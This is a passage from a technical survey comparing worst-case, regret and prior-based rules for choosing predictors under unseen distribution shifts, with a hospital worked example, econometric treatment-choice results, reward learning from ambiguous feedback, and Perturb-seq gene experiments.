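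A partial ranking can still be useful. Least squares at the first hospital has a robust risk between 2 and 5.24, and the seen-shift robust predictor has one between 1.2 and 4.44. These ranges overlap, but both predictors give the substance a weight of 0.8, so $b$ affects them equally and least squares has a risk 0.8 higher for every $b$. An analyst comparing two predictors should therefore calculate the range of the difference in risk instead of comparing the two ranges. For the pair with weights 0 and 0.8, subtracting the ends of their ranges would suggest a difference between −2.6 and 1.64, but the true limits are −1.6 and 1.6 because the same $b$ applies to both.

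The training data also rule out some weights. The best weight for a known $b$ is $(0.8+b)/2$, which lies between −0.1 and 0.9. A weight of 1, for example, is worse than 0.9 for every possible $b$. But each weight from −0.1 to 0.9 is best for some $b$, and the training data give no reason to prefer one of these to another.

### Minimising the worst-case robust risk

Kostin and colleagues choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case robust risk, as CRO does for causal diagrams. If $\gamma'$ is again the largest squared shift in the substance, the quantity to minimise is

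$$1.2 + (w-0.8)^2 + \gamma'(1+|w|)^2.$$

The paper's Theorem 3.1 describes how the lowest achievable value depends on the size of the shifts, and this dependence is very different for seen and unseen shifts.

For seen shifts, the lowest achievable risk levels off as the shifts grow. If the squared shift in age can be as large as $\gamma$, the best age coefficient adds $0.25\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ to the risk. This is 0.2 at $\gamma = 4$ and never exceeds 0.25, however large the shift, because a predictor can always use the true age coefficient of 1.

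No predictor has this option for the substance, because its effect is unknown. Once $\gamma'$ passes a threshold, the best predictor gives zero weight to the unseen directions, and its worst-case robust risk is

$$\gamma' C_{\ker}^2 + \min_{R^\top\beta=0}\Big[R(\beta;P_0)+\gamma(\beta^{\mathcal S}-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal S}-\beta)\Big].$$

The second part doesn't depend on $\gamma'$, so the lowest achievable risk rises linearly in $\gamma'$ with slope $C_{\ker}^2$. In the example, this risk is $1.84 + \gamma'$. Kostin and colleagues describe the predictor as abstaining in the unseen directions.

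To see why the best weight is exactly zero and not just small, expand the penalty for unseen shifts:

$$\gamma'(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta\|)^2 = \gamma'C_{\ker}^2 + 2\gamma'C_{\ker}\|R^\top\beta\| + \gamma'\|R^\top\beta\|^2.$$

The first term is constant. The last is flat at zero, so by itself it would shrink the weight without removing it. The middle term contains a length that isn't squared, which gives it a kink at zero: it rises at a rate of $2\gamma'C_{\ker}$ as soon as the weight moves away from zero in any direction. In the example, the first small increase in $w$ lowers the reference risk at a rate of 1.6 and raises the middle term at a rate of $2\gamma'$. If $\gamma'$ is at least 0.8, the increase isn't worth making. If $\gamma'$ is smaller, the best weight is

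$$w = \frac{0.8-\gamma'}{1+\gamma'}.$$

The theorem gives a general threshold,

$$\gamma'_{\text{th}} = \frac{(\kappa+1)\,\|RR^\top\Sigma^{\mathcal S}_{\eta,\xi}\|}{C_{\ker}}.$$

Here $\Sigma^{\mathcal S}_{\eta,\xi}$ is the covariance, in the reference environment, between the inputs and what remains of the outcome after subtracting the identified effects, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the inputs' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. In the example, $\kappa$ is 1 and the covariance with the substance is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.6. This guarantees zero weight but is twice what is necessary, because the proof uses $\gamma'C_{\ker}$ for the slope at the kink, which is half the actual value.

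The formula can also give too low a threshold when inputs are correlated. Suppose age and the substance had a correlation of 0.5, and the remaining part of recovery time had a covariance of 0.5 with age and none with the substance. The formula would give a threshold of 0, but the exact threshold would be 0.05. It is safer to find the best predictor that ignores the unseen directions, measure how steeply the rest of its risk falls in those directions, and compare that slope with $2\gamma'C_{\ker}$.

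For very small unseen shifts, the theorem gives a limit for the lowest achievable risk divided by $\gamma'$. This limit makes sense as a slope, the rate at which the lowest achievable risk starts to rise as $\gamma'$ increases from zero. The ratio itself becomes infinite, because the risk in the example approaches 1.2 rather than zero. In the example, the slope is $(1+0.8)^2 = 3.24$, and it falls to 1 as the predictor's weight on the substance shrinks to zero.

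The kink is at zero only because the limits on $b$ are symmetric around zero. If a doctor is sure that $b$ lies between 0 and 1, the kink moves to 0.5, the middle of the interval. The rule then gives $w = 0.5$, with a worst-case robust risk of 1.54. The best weight also depends on the analyst's choice of $C$. At $\gamma' = 1$, lowering $C_{\ker}$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the best weight from 0 to 0.15.

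### What anchor regression and least squares lose

Corollary 3.2 of the same paper applies this measure to anchor regression and to least squares on the pooled data. For each method, the worst-case robust risk increases linearly with $\gamma'$, with slope $(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta\|)^2$, where $\|R^\top\beta\|$ is the length of the method's coefficients in the unseen directions. In the example, both methods and least squares at the first hospital alone give the substance a weight of 0.8, so all three slopes are 3.24. The table gives the worst-case robust risks when age may also shift by up to 2.

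| Largest substance shift | Best weight | Lowest achievable | Seen-shift robust predictor | Least squares at the first hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.85 | 2.01 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.84 | 4.44 | 5.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.84 | 14.16 | 14.96 |
| 5 | 0 | 26.84 | 82.20 | 83.00 |

The seen-shift robust predictor, which anchor regression produces here, is almost optimal when the substance can shift only slightly. At a shift of 5, its worst-case robust risk is three times the lowest achievable. Its advantage over least squares comes entirely from its better age coefficient and is 0.8 in every row, so it matters a lot in the first row and very little in the last.

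The corollary implies that anchor regression and least squares deteriorate at the same rate when every test shift is in a new direction. In the example, the slopes are identical because age and the substance are uncorrelated, so changing the age coefficient leaves the substance's weight at 0.8. With correlated inputs, the two methods can weight the unseen directions differently and the slopes can differ somewhat, although both risks still rise linearly. Kostin and colleagues derive the same pattern for DRIG.

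Anchor regression would remain optimal for larger unseen shifts only if it already gave no weight to the directions of those shifts. In the example, this would require the substance to have no association with recovery at the first hospital. The table also shows that giving these directions no weight doesn't make a predictor safe. If a shift of 5 is possible, even the best predictor has a worst-case robust risk of almost 27, and the authority may reasonably decide not to use any predictor.

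### Minimising the largest regret

The worst-case rule judges a predictor by how large its risk could be, even when no predictor could have done much better. Regret subtracts the unavoidable part. It is a predictor's robust risk minus the lowest robust risk that someone who knew the true model could have achieved. With $\gamma' = 1$, the regret of a weight $w$ is

$$2\left(w-\frac{0.8+b}{2}\right)^2,$$

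which is twice the squared distance from the best weight for that $b$. Since the best weight lies somewhere between −0.1 and 0.9, the largest regret is smallest in the middle, at $w = 0.4$.

| Weight on the substance | Robust risk if $b=-1$ | Robust risk if $b=0$ | Robust risk if $b=1$ | Largest regret | Average if $b$ is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 1.84 | 2.84 | 1.62 | 2.17 |
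| 0.4 | 3.32 | 1.52 | 1.72 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| 0.8 | 4.44 | 1.84 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 2.17 |
| Best weight for that $b$ | 2.82 | 1.52 | 1.22 | | |

The worst-case rule chooses the first row, which has a risk of 2.84 whether $b = -1$ or $b = 1$. That is close to the best possible risk of 2.82 when $b = -1$, but well above the best possible risk of 1.22 when $b = 1$. The regret rule's choice has a higher worst-case risk, 3.32, but its risk is never more than 0.5 above the best achievable.

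In the linear model, the regret rule has a simple solution. If the only limit on the unidentified effects is the length $C_{\ker}$, every compatible model has a mirror image in which those effects have the opposite sign. Moving the predictor towards the best choice for one model moves it away from the best choice for the mirror image. The largest regret is therefore lowest at the centre, which is the robust predictor for the model whose unidentified effects are all zero:

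$$\beta = \beta^{\mathcal S} + (\Sigma_\eta + M_{\text{test}})^{-1}\Sigma^{\mathcal S}_{\eta,\xi}.$$

In this formula, $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs in the reference environment. The hospital numbers give $(1.1, 0.4)$.

This predictor doesn't depend on $C$. If $b$ could lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the best weight under the regret rule would still be 0.4, although the largest regret would rise from 0.5 to 2. The worst-case rule's choice depends on $C$ for small unseen shifts, and so does the threshold at which it abstains. Since $C$ is usually the number with the least evidence behind it, not depending on it is a practical advantage of the regret rule. The advantage disappears if a doctor sets asymmetric limits on $b$. With $b$ between 0 and 1, for example, the regret rule chooses a weight of 0.65.

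An old objection to regret is that the choice can depend on options that nobody would pick. Suppose the authority bans negative weights. The weight of 0.4 is still allowed, but the ban removes −0.1, the best weight for $b = -1$. The authority then measures regret at $b = -1$ against a weight of 0, which is slightly worse, and the rule's choice moves from 0.4 to 0.405. The effect is tiny here, but it means the authority has to say which predictors it counts as available before calculating any regrets.

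### Averaging over a prior

Someone who can say how likely each value of $b$ is can choose the predictor with the lowest average robust risk. Because the loss is squared, only the mean of the prior affects the choice. At $\gamma' = 1$ the best weight is

$$w = \frac{0.8+\mathbb{E}[b]}{2}.$$

A uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1 and a prior that puts half the probability on each end both have a mean of zero, and both give a weight of 0.4, the same as the regret rule. A doctor whose prior has a mean of 0.5 would choose a weight of 0.65.

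According to the formula, the worst-case rule's weight of 0 is the best choice on average only if $b$ has a mean of −0.8, for example if there is a 90% chance that $b$ is −1 and a 10% chance that it is 1. Few doctors would believe this about a substance that goes with slower recovery. People who use the worst-case rule don't have to believe it, since they want a guarantee rather than the best average, but the comparison shows how pessimistic the rule is.

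Unlike most priors, a prior on $b$ doesn't matter less as training data accumulate. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each model by the probability of the data under that model, and the training data are equally probable for every $b$. Doctors who start with prior means of 0 and 0.5 will still disagree after a million more patients. The decision therefore depends on the prior even with unlimited data. In *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023) give this as a reason for avoiding priors on partially identified quantities.

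Better data on the substance's association with recovery would still change a doctor's view of $b$ if the doctor believes the substance's effect is probably about half of that association. But the change would depend on this assumed link, which the training data can't check. A uniform prior is no more neutral, because it assumes the substance is as likely to speed recovery as to delay it.

### The same dispute over choosing treatments

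Econometricians have debated these rules mainly for treatment choice, where a planner decides whether to adopt a new policy whose benefit the data don't fully identify. Manski compares the rules for two treatments, A and B, whose average outcomes lie between known limits. Suppose survival is between 40% and 60% under A and between 30% and 90% under B. Under the maximin rule, which is the worst-case rule stated in terms of benefits, the planner chooses A because 40% is above 30%. Under the regret rule, the planner compares how much survival each choice could lose relative to the other. Survival could be up to 50 percentage points lower under A than under B, but at most 30 points lower under B than under A, so the planner chooses B.

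If the planner can split the population, the regret rule gives B to the fraction

$$\frac{U_B-L_A}{(U_B-L_A)+(U_A-L_B)},$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper limits. Here that is 62.5% of patients, and the largest loss falls to about 19 points. Splitting limits the harm from either mistake, whereas the maximin rule would still give everyone A.

A similar disagreement arises if the authority can only buy one of two finished predictors, the first ignoring the substance and the second giving it a weight of 0.8. Suppose a doctor has narrowed $b$ to between −0.5 and 1. The worst-case risk is 2.84 for the first predictor and 2.89 for the second, so the worst-case rule picks the first. But wrongly ignoring the substance could add 1.6 to the risk, compared with only 0.8 for wrongly using it, so someone minimising regret between these two would choose the second.

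*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) proves several results that make it harder to avoid choosing between rules. It assumes that the planner sees normally distributed estimates, and that for some possible expected values of those estimates the policy could be either beneficial or harmful.

Under these assumptions, every decision rule is admissible, which means that no other rule does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. Suppose two rules adopt the policy with different probabilities for the same distribution of data. The one that adopts more often is better if the policy helps and worse if it harms. The data are consistent with both possibilities, so neither rule dominates the other. When the data identify the benefit, admissibility rules out many decision rules. In the simplest case, with a single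 normal estimate of the benefit, the only admissible rules are those that adopt the policy when the estimate exceeds some fixed threshold. Under partial identification, a planner needs a stronger criterion than admissibility to choose among rules.

They also show that maximin can recommend ignoring all the data. If the current policy has a known benefit of zero and the new one might do harm, any rule that sometimes adopts the new policy risks adopting it when it is harmful. Never adopting it guarantees zero, so that is the maximin choice, however encouraging the estimates are. This can happen even when the data identify the benefit exactly, so partial identification isn't the cause. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) avoids maximin for a similar reason. It studies someone who doesn't know how informative a signal is, and under maximin that person would assume the signal was worthless and disregard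 it.

This criticism applies only partly to predictors. In the hospital example, the worst-case rule still uses everything the data identify about age. But at $\gamma' = 1$ it gives the substance zero weight whenever its association with recovery is between −1 and 1 day per unit. Associations of 0.1 and 0.9 would lead to the same predictor, although the second is far more useful in a hospital where nothing has shifted.

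Regret has a different problem in treatment choice. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that infinitely many rules share the lowest maximum regret if the identified range is wide enough compared with sampling error. In their main example, a planner extrapolates from the most similar country with an estimate, and the problem appears once the effects in the two countries could differ by more than about 1.25 standard errors. Beyond that point, no rule that adopts the policy whenever a weighted sum of the estimates exceeds a threshold minimises maximum regret. Among rules based on the best such sum, those that do minimise it recommend treating only a fraction of the population for some estimates.

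These rules can lead to different decisions. With numbers based on an earlier empirical study, an estimated effect of 19 means treating everyone under one rule and about 91% of people under another. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that splits the population least often.

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) had already given an exact regret-minimising rule for a broad class of these problems. The rule uses a weighted sum of the estimates, and it splits or randomises only when the identified range is large relative to sampling error. Yata used it to decide whether a school-building programme in Burkina Faso should be extended to the top 20% of previously ineligible villages. Under the rule, the programme should not be extended, because the schools would not be cost-effective. This result held over a plausible range of assumptions about how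 quickly the effect changes from village to village. Such exact solutions are rare, and *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) develops a numerical method for problems that lack one.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, penalise large regrets more heavily by squaring regret before averaging it over possible samples. Their best rule always treats a fraction of the population, given by

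$$\frac{e^{2a^*\hat t}}{e^{2a^*\hat t}+1}.$$

Here $\hat t$ is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The constant $a^*$ is about 1.23 when the data identify the effect and smaller when they don't. For $\hat t = 1.96$, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the rule assigns treatment to 99% of people if $a^*$ is 1.23 and 88% if it is 0.5. As the identified range widens, the fraction treated approaches one half.

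When the training distributions are known, there is no need to randomise when choosing a predictor's coefficients, and the problem of multiple solutions doesn't arise. Using an intermediate weight always beats picking at random between two extremes. For example, tossing a coin between weights of 0 and 0.8 gives an average risk 0.32 higher than using 0.4, for every value of $b$. Only one predictor has the lowest maximum regret, because regret curves upwards in the coefficients under every model. Squaring the regret doesn't change this choice, because there is no sampling error. These complications return when the authority has to choose between finished products from limited data.

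Christensen and colleagues combine two of the approaches by taking the worst case, in risk or regret, over the quantities the data can't identify and averaging over sampling error in those it can. In the treatment problem, they calculate the most the planner could lose by adopting the policy and by rejecting it, average each loss over the plausible values of the estimates, and choose the option with the smaller average. This is easy to compute and needs no prior on the unidentified quantities.

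Christensen and colleagues' rule can also lead to a different choice than the common shortcut of treating the estimates as exact. The limits on a policy's effect are often the highest or lowest of several estimates, so errors in those estimates don't simply cancel. When Christensen and colleagues used 14 trials of job training to decide whether to offer it to young men and young women in Germany, their rule and the shortcut led to different decisions for some groups.

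### When each rule is at its best

Minimising the worst-case risk is most convincing when there is a firm limit on acceptable error, or when an adversary will choose the shift after seeing the predictor. If patients come to harm once the robust risk exceeds 3, a weight of 0 on the substance stays within the limit for every compatible $b$, while a weight of 0.4 exceeds it for some. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) fairly calls maximin intentionally ultra-conservative, but that is not an objection when a single failure is intolerable.

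Without such a limit, the case for regret is stronger in the hospital example. Compared with 0.4, a weight of 0 lowers the risk by at most 0.48 and can raise it by as much as 1.12. The weight of 0 does better only if $b$ is below −0.4, meaning that the substance speeds recovery considerably even though patients with more of it recover more slowly. A small maximum regret means that the predictor's risk is close to the lowest possible whichever compatible model is true, but that risk may still be large. An authority that uses the regret rule should also check the worst-case risk, because a risk 0.5 above the best possible may be unacceptable when the best possible is 2.82.

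A prior is the best choice when it rests on evidence from outside the training data. For instance, trials of similar drugs might show that lowering such substances usually shortens recovery by about half a day per unit. Ignoring this would waste information, and the other two rules use it only as a limit on $b$. Averaging also suits an authority that will make many similar decisions, since gains in one can offset errors in another. But if two experts disagree about the prior, the authority should calculate the choice under both. In the hospital example, means of 0 and 0.5 lead to weights of 0.4 and 0.65, and each choice raises average risk by only 0.125 if the other expert is right.

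### Learning a reward from ambiguous feedback

The same choice arises in reward learning, where a computer uses demonstrations or choices between alternatives to infer what someone wants. It learns a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a numerical score and can be used to plan. Many reward functions usually fit the same feedback. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and proceed as if it were correct.

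They propose choosing the output whose largest loss over all the compatible reward functions is smallest. When the task is planning, the loss is a regret, the gap between the best plan's reward and the chosen plan's. Their method is then the regret rule, even though they describe it as minimising the worst case.

The solution is again a midpoint for one task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one way of acting to another under absolute-error loss. If the strength of preference ranges from $m$ to $M$ across the compatible reward functions, the best estimate is $(m+M)/2$ and the largest possible error is $(M-m)/2$. With limited data, the paper's algorithm estimates $m$ and $M$ and takes the midpoint.

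In one demonstration, a simulated person called Alice values balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road. A computer must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true figure is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback narrow it only to between −0.62 and 1.02. The computer therefore estimates 0.20, the midpoint, which guarantees an error of at most 0.82. An arbitrarily chosen reward function consistent with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

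Since the range includes both positive and negative values, the feedback doesn't show which way of steering Alice prefers. The estimate of 0.20 limits the possible error but isn't evidence that she prefers the right. Someone who had to choose and wanted to limit the possible loss would still steer right, because the loss from wrongly steering right is at most 0.62, while the loss from wrongly steering left could be 1.02. Lazzati and Metelli note that the largest loss can be too high to accept even for the best choice. The remedy is then to collect more feedback or, if none is available, to settle for a weaker guarantee.

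## Fitting the predictor and testing it on shifts left out of training

The decision rules so far require the health authority to know the training distributions exactly. In practice, it must estimate which directions of shift the training data cover from a limited number of patient records. Kostin and colleagues give a procedure for this and test it in a simulation and on gene data. Neither test includes ridge regression, a much simpler method that might do nearly as well.

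### From records to a predictor

The analyst supplies the records from each environment, a shift bound $M_{\text{test}}$ and the shift sizes $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$. The algorithm of Kostin and colleagues then has five steps:

1. Estimate the seen directions. Subtract the reference environment's average inputs from all the data. For each other environment, take the difference between its covariance matrix and the reference's, and add $\hat\mu_e\hat\mu_e^\top$, where $\hat\mu_e$ is its average shift. Add up these matrices. The range of the total is the estimated seen space $\hat{\mathcal S}$.
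2. Split the shift bound by projection, as before, to get $\hat M_{\text{seen}}$ and $\hat R$. An analyst with no view about future shifts can let $\hat R$ cover every unseen direction.
3. Estimate the identified coefficients $\hat\beta^{\mathcal S}$. Fit anchor regression with a very large $\gamma$, or DRIG if the environments also differ in spread, and keep only the part of the coefficients that lies in $\hat{\mathcal S}$.
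4. Choose $C$, the limit on the length of the causal coefficients, and calculate $\hat C_{\ker}$ from it.
5. Find the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_0}\big(Y_{0,i}-\beta^\top X_{0,i}\big)^2+\gamma(\hat\beta^{\mathcal S}-\beta)^\top\hat M_{\text{seen}}(\hat\beta^{\mathcal S}-\beta)+\gamma'\big(\hat C_{\ker}+\|\hat R^\top\beta\|\big)^2,$$

where $n_0$ is the number of records from the reference environment.

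This loss is the earlier formula for the worst-case robust risk, with estimates in place of the true quantities. Its second term pulls the predictor towards the identified effects, and its third shrinks the coefficients in the unseen directions. It has a single minimum, which standard software finds quickly.

In the hospital example, step 3 gives $(1, 0.8)$ before the projection. The projection keeps the 1, which is the true effect of age, and drops the 0.8, which is only the substance's association with recovery. With the earlier limits ($\gamma = 4$, $\gamma' = 1$ and $C^2 = 2$), step 5 gives $(1.1, 0)$.

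The first term should be an average in any implementation. Kostin and colleagues print a sum in their description of the algorithm, which would make the two penalties matter less as the number of records grows, but their consistency proof uses the average.

### Deciding how many directions were seen

That proof shows that the fitted predictor approaches the true worst-case robust predictor as the number of records grows. It requires mild conditions, such as reference inputs that vary in every direction, and one demanding condition, that the estimates from steps 1 to 3 also approach their true values. For step 3, this convergence relies partly on a conjecture about how anchor regression behaves as $\gamma$ grows without limit. The proof gives no rate of convergence, so we can't tell from it how many records are enough.

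Step 1 is the most fragile because, in a finite sample, chance differences between the covariance matrices make the total slightly different from zero in every direction. Its range is then the whole input space, so no direction counts as unseen. The analyst has to decide which differences are real. Kostin and colleagues note that this is possible if the number of directions with real differences is known, as when environments differ only in their averages, or if a few directions clearly stand out.

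Counting too many directions as seen can do serious harm. Suppose each hospital has a thousand patients. The substance's variance might be 1.00 in the first hospital and 1.05 in the second, and its covariance with recovery 0.80 and 0.75. An analyst who treats the substance as a seen direction would divide −0.05 by 0.05 and estimate its effect $b$ as −1. If the second covariance had been 0.90, the estimate would have been 2. Both estimates are noise, but the second term of the loss would pull the predictor towards them. Counting too few directions is safer but wastes information, because the third term then shrinks coefficients that the data identify.

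*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem. It uses pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction, such as one bird photographed against two backgrounds, to estimate which directions a predictor should ignore. Part of its upper bound on the predictor's risk grows with the ratio of the noise to the weakest genuine signal, and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. A direction along which the training pairs differ only slightly is therefore hard to recover, even if they differ a lot along others.

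The analyst has to choose the constants $C$, $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$, and consistency doesn't help, because with more patients the procedure converges to the best predictor for whatever values were chosen. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tried to choose $\gamma$ from data, using records of 400,000 patients in nine databases. They left out one database at a time and picked the $\gamma$ with the lowest average error on the one left out. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the six more typical databases but too small for three very different ones, including a Chinese children's hospital. Choosing $\gamma'$ this way is harder, because a left-out environment is informative only if it moved the inputs in a direction that the others did not.

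### A simulation of the worst case

Kostin and colleagues first tested the procedure on simulated data with 15 inputs. The training data came from six environments, each with a different random shift in the input averages, so they covered six of the 15 directions. The researchers chose the most harmful model compatible with these data as the true one. In that model, the causal coefficients in the unseen directions pointed the opposite way from the noise-induced associations that mislead least squares.

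When the test shifts stayed in seen directions, the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor levelled off as the shifts grew, while the error of least squares kept rising in proportion to $\gamma$. When the researchers added shifts in two unseen directions, all three errors rose linearly with $\gamma'$. The errors of anchor regression and least squares rose much faster than that of the worst-case robust predictor, which stayed close to the theoretical minimum.

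This confirms that the formulas work with finite samples when the analyst knows the shift sizes, which the simulation supplied. It can't show how often the cautious predictor would do better in practice, because the researchers chose the true model to be the worst one. In the hospital example, this choice corresponds to $b = -1$. If $b$ were 0.8, the cautious predictor, which ignores the substance, would have a robust risk of 2.48, compared with 1.20 for the seen-shift robust predictor.

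### Suppressing one gene at a time

The real data come from Perturb-seq, a technique that suppresses one gene at a time and measures the activity of many genes in each cell. Kostin and colleagues used 162,751 human cells and selected 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells. Each gene served in turn as the outcome, and the three genes most strongly correlated with it served as inputs.

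The training data for each problem consisted of 10,691 untreated cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed. To create unseen shifts, the researchers built test sets in which 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments that suppressed one of the other two input genes, and the rest came from the experiment used in training. They also varied the strength of the shift, from using only the tenth of cells closest to the untreated average to using the closest nine-tenths. Each reported error is an average over 84 fits, with three training experiments for each outcome gene.

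Anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test set contained no unseen directions. Once it contained some, they did worse than least squares, and the worst-case robust predictor did better than all three. Its lead widened as the unseen share rose. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably.

The widening lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average squared error on a mixed test set is a weighted average of the errors on its two parts. Apart from sampling noise, the results at 33% and 67% follow from those at 0% and 100%. The hospital example shows the same pattern. Suppose $b = -1$, one test hospital has patients who score 2 higher on age, and another gives a drug that raises the substance by 1. The table shows the risk for different shares of test patients from the hospital with the drug.

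| Predictor | 0% unseen | 33% | 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares at the first hospital (1.5, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2.75 | 3.49 | 4.24 |
| Seen-shift robust predictor (1.1, 0.8) | 1.20 | 2.27 | 3.33 | 4.40 |
| Worst-case robust predictor (1.1, 0) | 1.84 | 2.16 | 2.48 | 2.80 |

The values in each row change linearly from one end to the other. The table also suggests why anchor regression and DRIG could fall behind least squares. They give up some accuracy to protect against the training shift, and that protection doesn't help with patients whose age hasn't shifted. In the example, least squares overtakes the seen-shift robust predictor only when the unseen share passes 83%, whereas in the gene data it was already ahead at 33%.

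### Could plain shrinkage explain the gain?

The third term of the loss shrinks some of the coefficients. Ridge regression, which adds $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$ to the least-squares loss, shrinks all of them without using any information about environments or directions. If ridge regression did as well on the gene data, the gain would not be evidence that separating seen from unseen directions helps.

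Ridge regression does surprisingly well in the hospital example. With $\lambda = 0.5$ at the first hospital, it gives the coefficients $(1, 0.53)$. If age may shift by 2 or the substance by 1, and $b$ lies between −1 and 1, its worst-case robust risk is 3.67. Least squares has a worst-case robust risk of 5.24 and the lowest achievable is 2.84, so ridge regression achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement over least squares. It also beats the seen-shift robust predictor, which has a worst-case robust risk of 4.44.

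Kostin and colleagues used least squares, anchor regression, DRIG and invariant causal prediction (a search for invariant sets of inputs) as baselines, but not ridge regression. They set $\gamma$ to 50 for all the methods that use it, and they don't report $\gamma'$ or describe any tuning. The stable error could also come from a predictor that hardly uses its inputs, because such a predictor is insensitive to shifts in them.

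Setting $\gamma$ to 50 everywhere may not have made the comparison fair. Kostin and colleagues define each environment's weight in anchor regression as its share of the records, and the 20 treated cells were about 0.2% of the training set. With that weight, $\gamma = 50$ protects only against mean shifts up to about 0.3 times as large as the one seen in training. The worst-case robust predictor used an unweighted matrix, so the same $\gamma$ could have protected it against much larger shifts.

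Other real data suggest that ordinary shrinkage and protection against shifts overlap. When Londschien and colleagues made the ordinary penalty in anchor regression ten times stronger, the best value of $\gamma$ fell about tenfold. They know of no earlier work that observed or explained this.

Adding ridge regression and ridge-penalized anchor regression to the gene experiment, each tuned without the test data, would help separate the explanations. Running the worst-case method with random directions in place of the estimated unseen ones would also help. If that method's error barely changed, the gain would be due to shrinkage in general.

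Even clearly outperforming ridge regression on one dataset would not confirm the linear model, because a method can predict well when its assumptions are wrong. Kostin and colleagues call it surprising that their method did so well outside the setting where they can prove it optimal. The gene data would allow a more direct check of the model. The three suppression experiments give three differences in averages, which are usually enough to estimate all three causal coefficients. The analyst could then test whether those coefficients also explain the differences in covariance.

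### What more training environments add

In a Perturb-seq experiment from October 2026, *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* varied the number of training environments instead. It used a different human cell line, RPE1, and predicted one gene's activity from nine other genes. The training data combined untreated cells with cells from up to ten suppression experiments, one for each of the ten genes. Each of the 50 test environments suppressed a gene outside this group.

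*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* also introduced the CvM penalty, named after the Cramér–von Mises statistic. It penalises a predictor if its squared error tends to be larger for some predicted values than for others. A predictor that matches the true causal function has no such pattern, provided the noise in the outcome is independent of its predictions. Because this pattern can be detected within a single environment, the penalty works without any training shifts.

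The table gives the largest error over the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data.

| Suppression experiments in training | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | CvM penalty | DRIG with CvM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
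| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

DRIG improves a great deal as training environments are added, as we would expect from the linear model, since each new experiment can turn an unseen direction into a seen one. Least squares also improves, by about a quarter, although it doesn't use the environment labels. The CvM penalty helps most when there are few environments and gains almost nothing from extra ones.

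These figures show what each method could achieve with ideal settings. For every draw, the researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest worst-case error on the test environments, which they note nobody could do in practice. This favours methods with more settings to choose from, and least squares had none. Following an earlier study, they also chose the 50 test environments where least squares, fitted to untreated cells, had the largest errors, which puts it at a further disadvantage.

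The experiment also does not cleanly test unseen input directions, because suppressing an outside gene can change the outcome gene without acting through the nine inputs, and one of the training experiments suppressed the outcome gene itself. The comparison includes neither ridge regression nor the worst-case robust predictor of Kostin and colleagues, so the question about shrinkage remains open.

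### Invariance methods against ERM

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which ignores environments, has often done as well as invariance methods on standard benchmarks. In the best-known comparison, from 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz evaluated prominent methods under the same conditions and found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat them on several benchmarks, as *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) recounts. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists similar findings on WILDS, another benchmark, and in federated learning, where the training data stay with their separate owners.

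Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested whether predictors do better when they use only inputs that cause the outcome. They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, predictors that used all the inputs were more accurate than those that used only causal ones, both in the training domains and in new ones. The causal predictors' accuracy also fell at least as much in new domains. Nastl and Hardt conclude that practitioners might as well train the best possible model on all available inputs.

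*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes what this shows about causal theory. Several inputs that Nastl and Hardt classed as causal changed their relation to the outcome between domains, so the theory's assumptions did not hold. Some non-causal inputs were useful because their relation to the outcome stayed stable. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does little to weaken the practical advice, because someone without outcomes from the new domain can't check which relations have stayed stable there.

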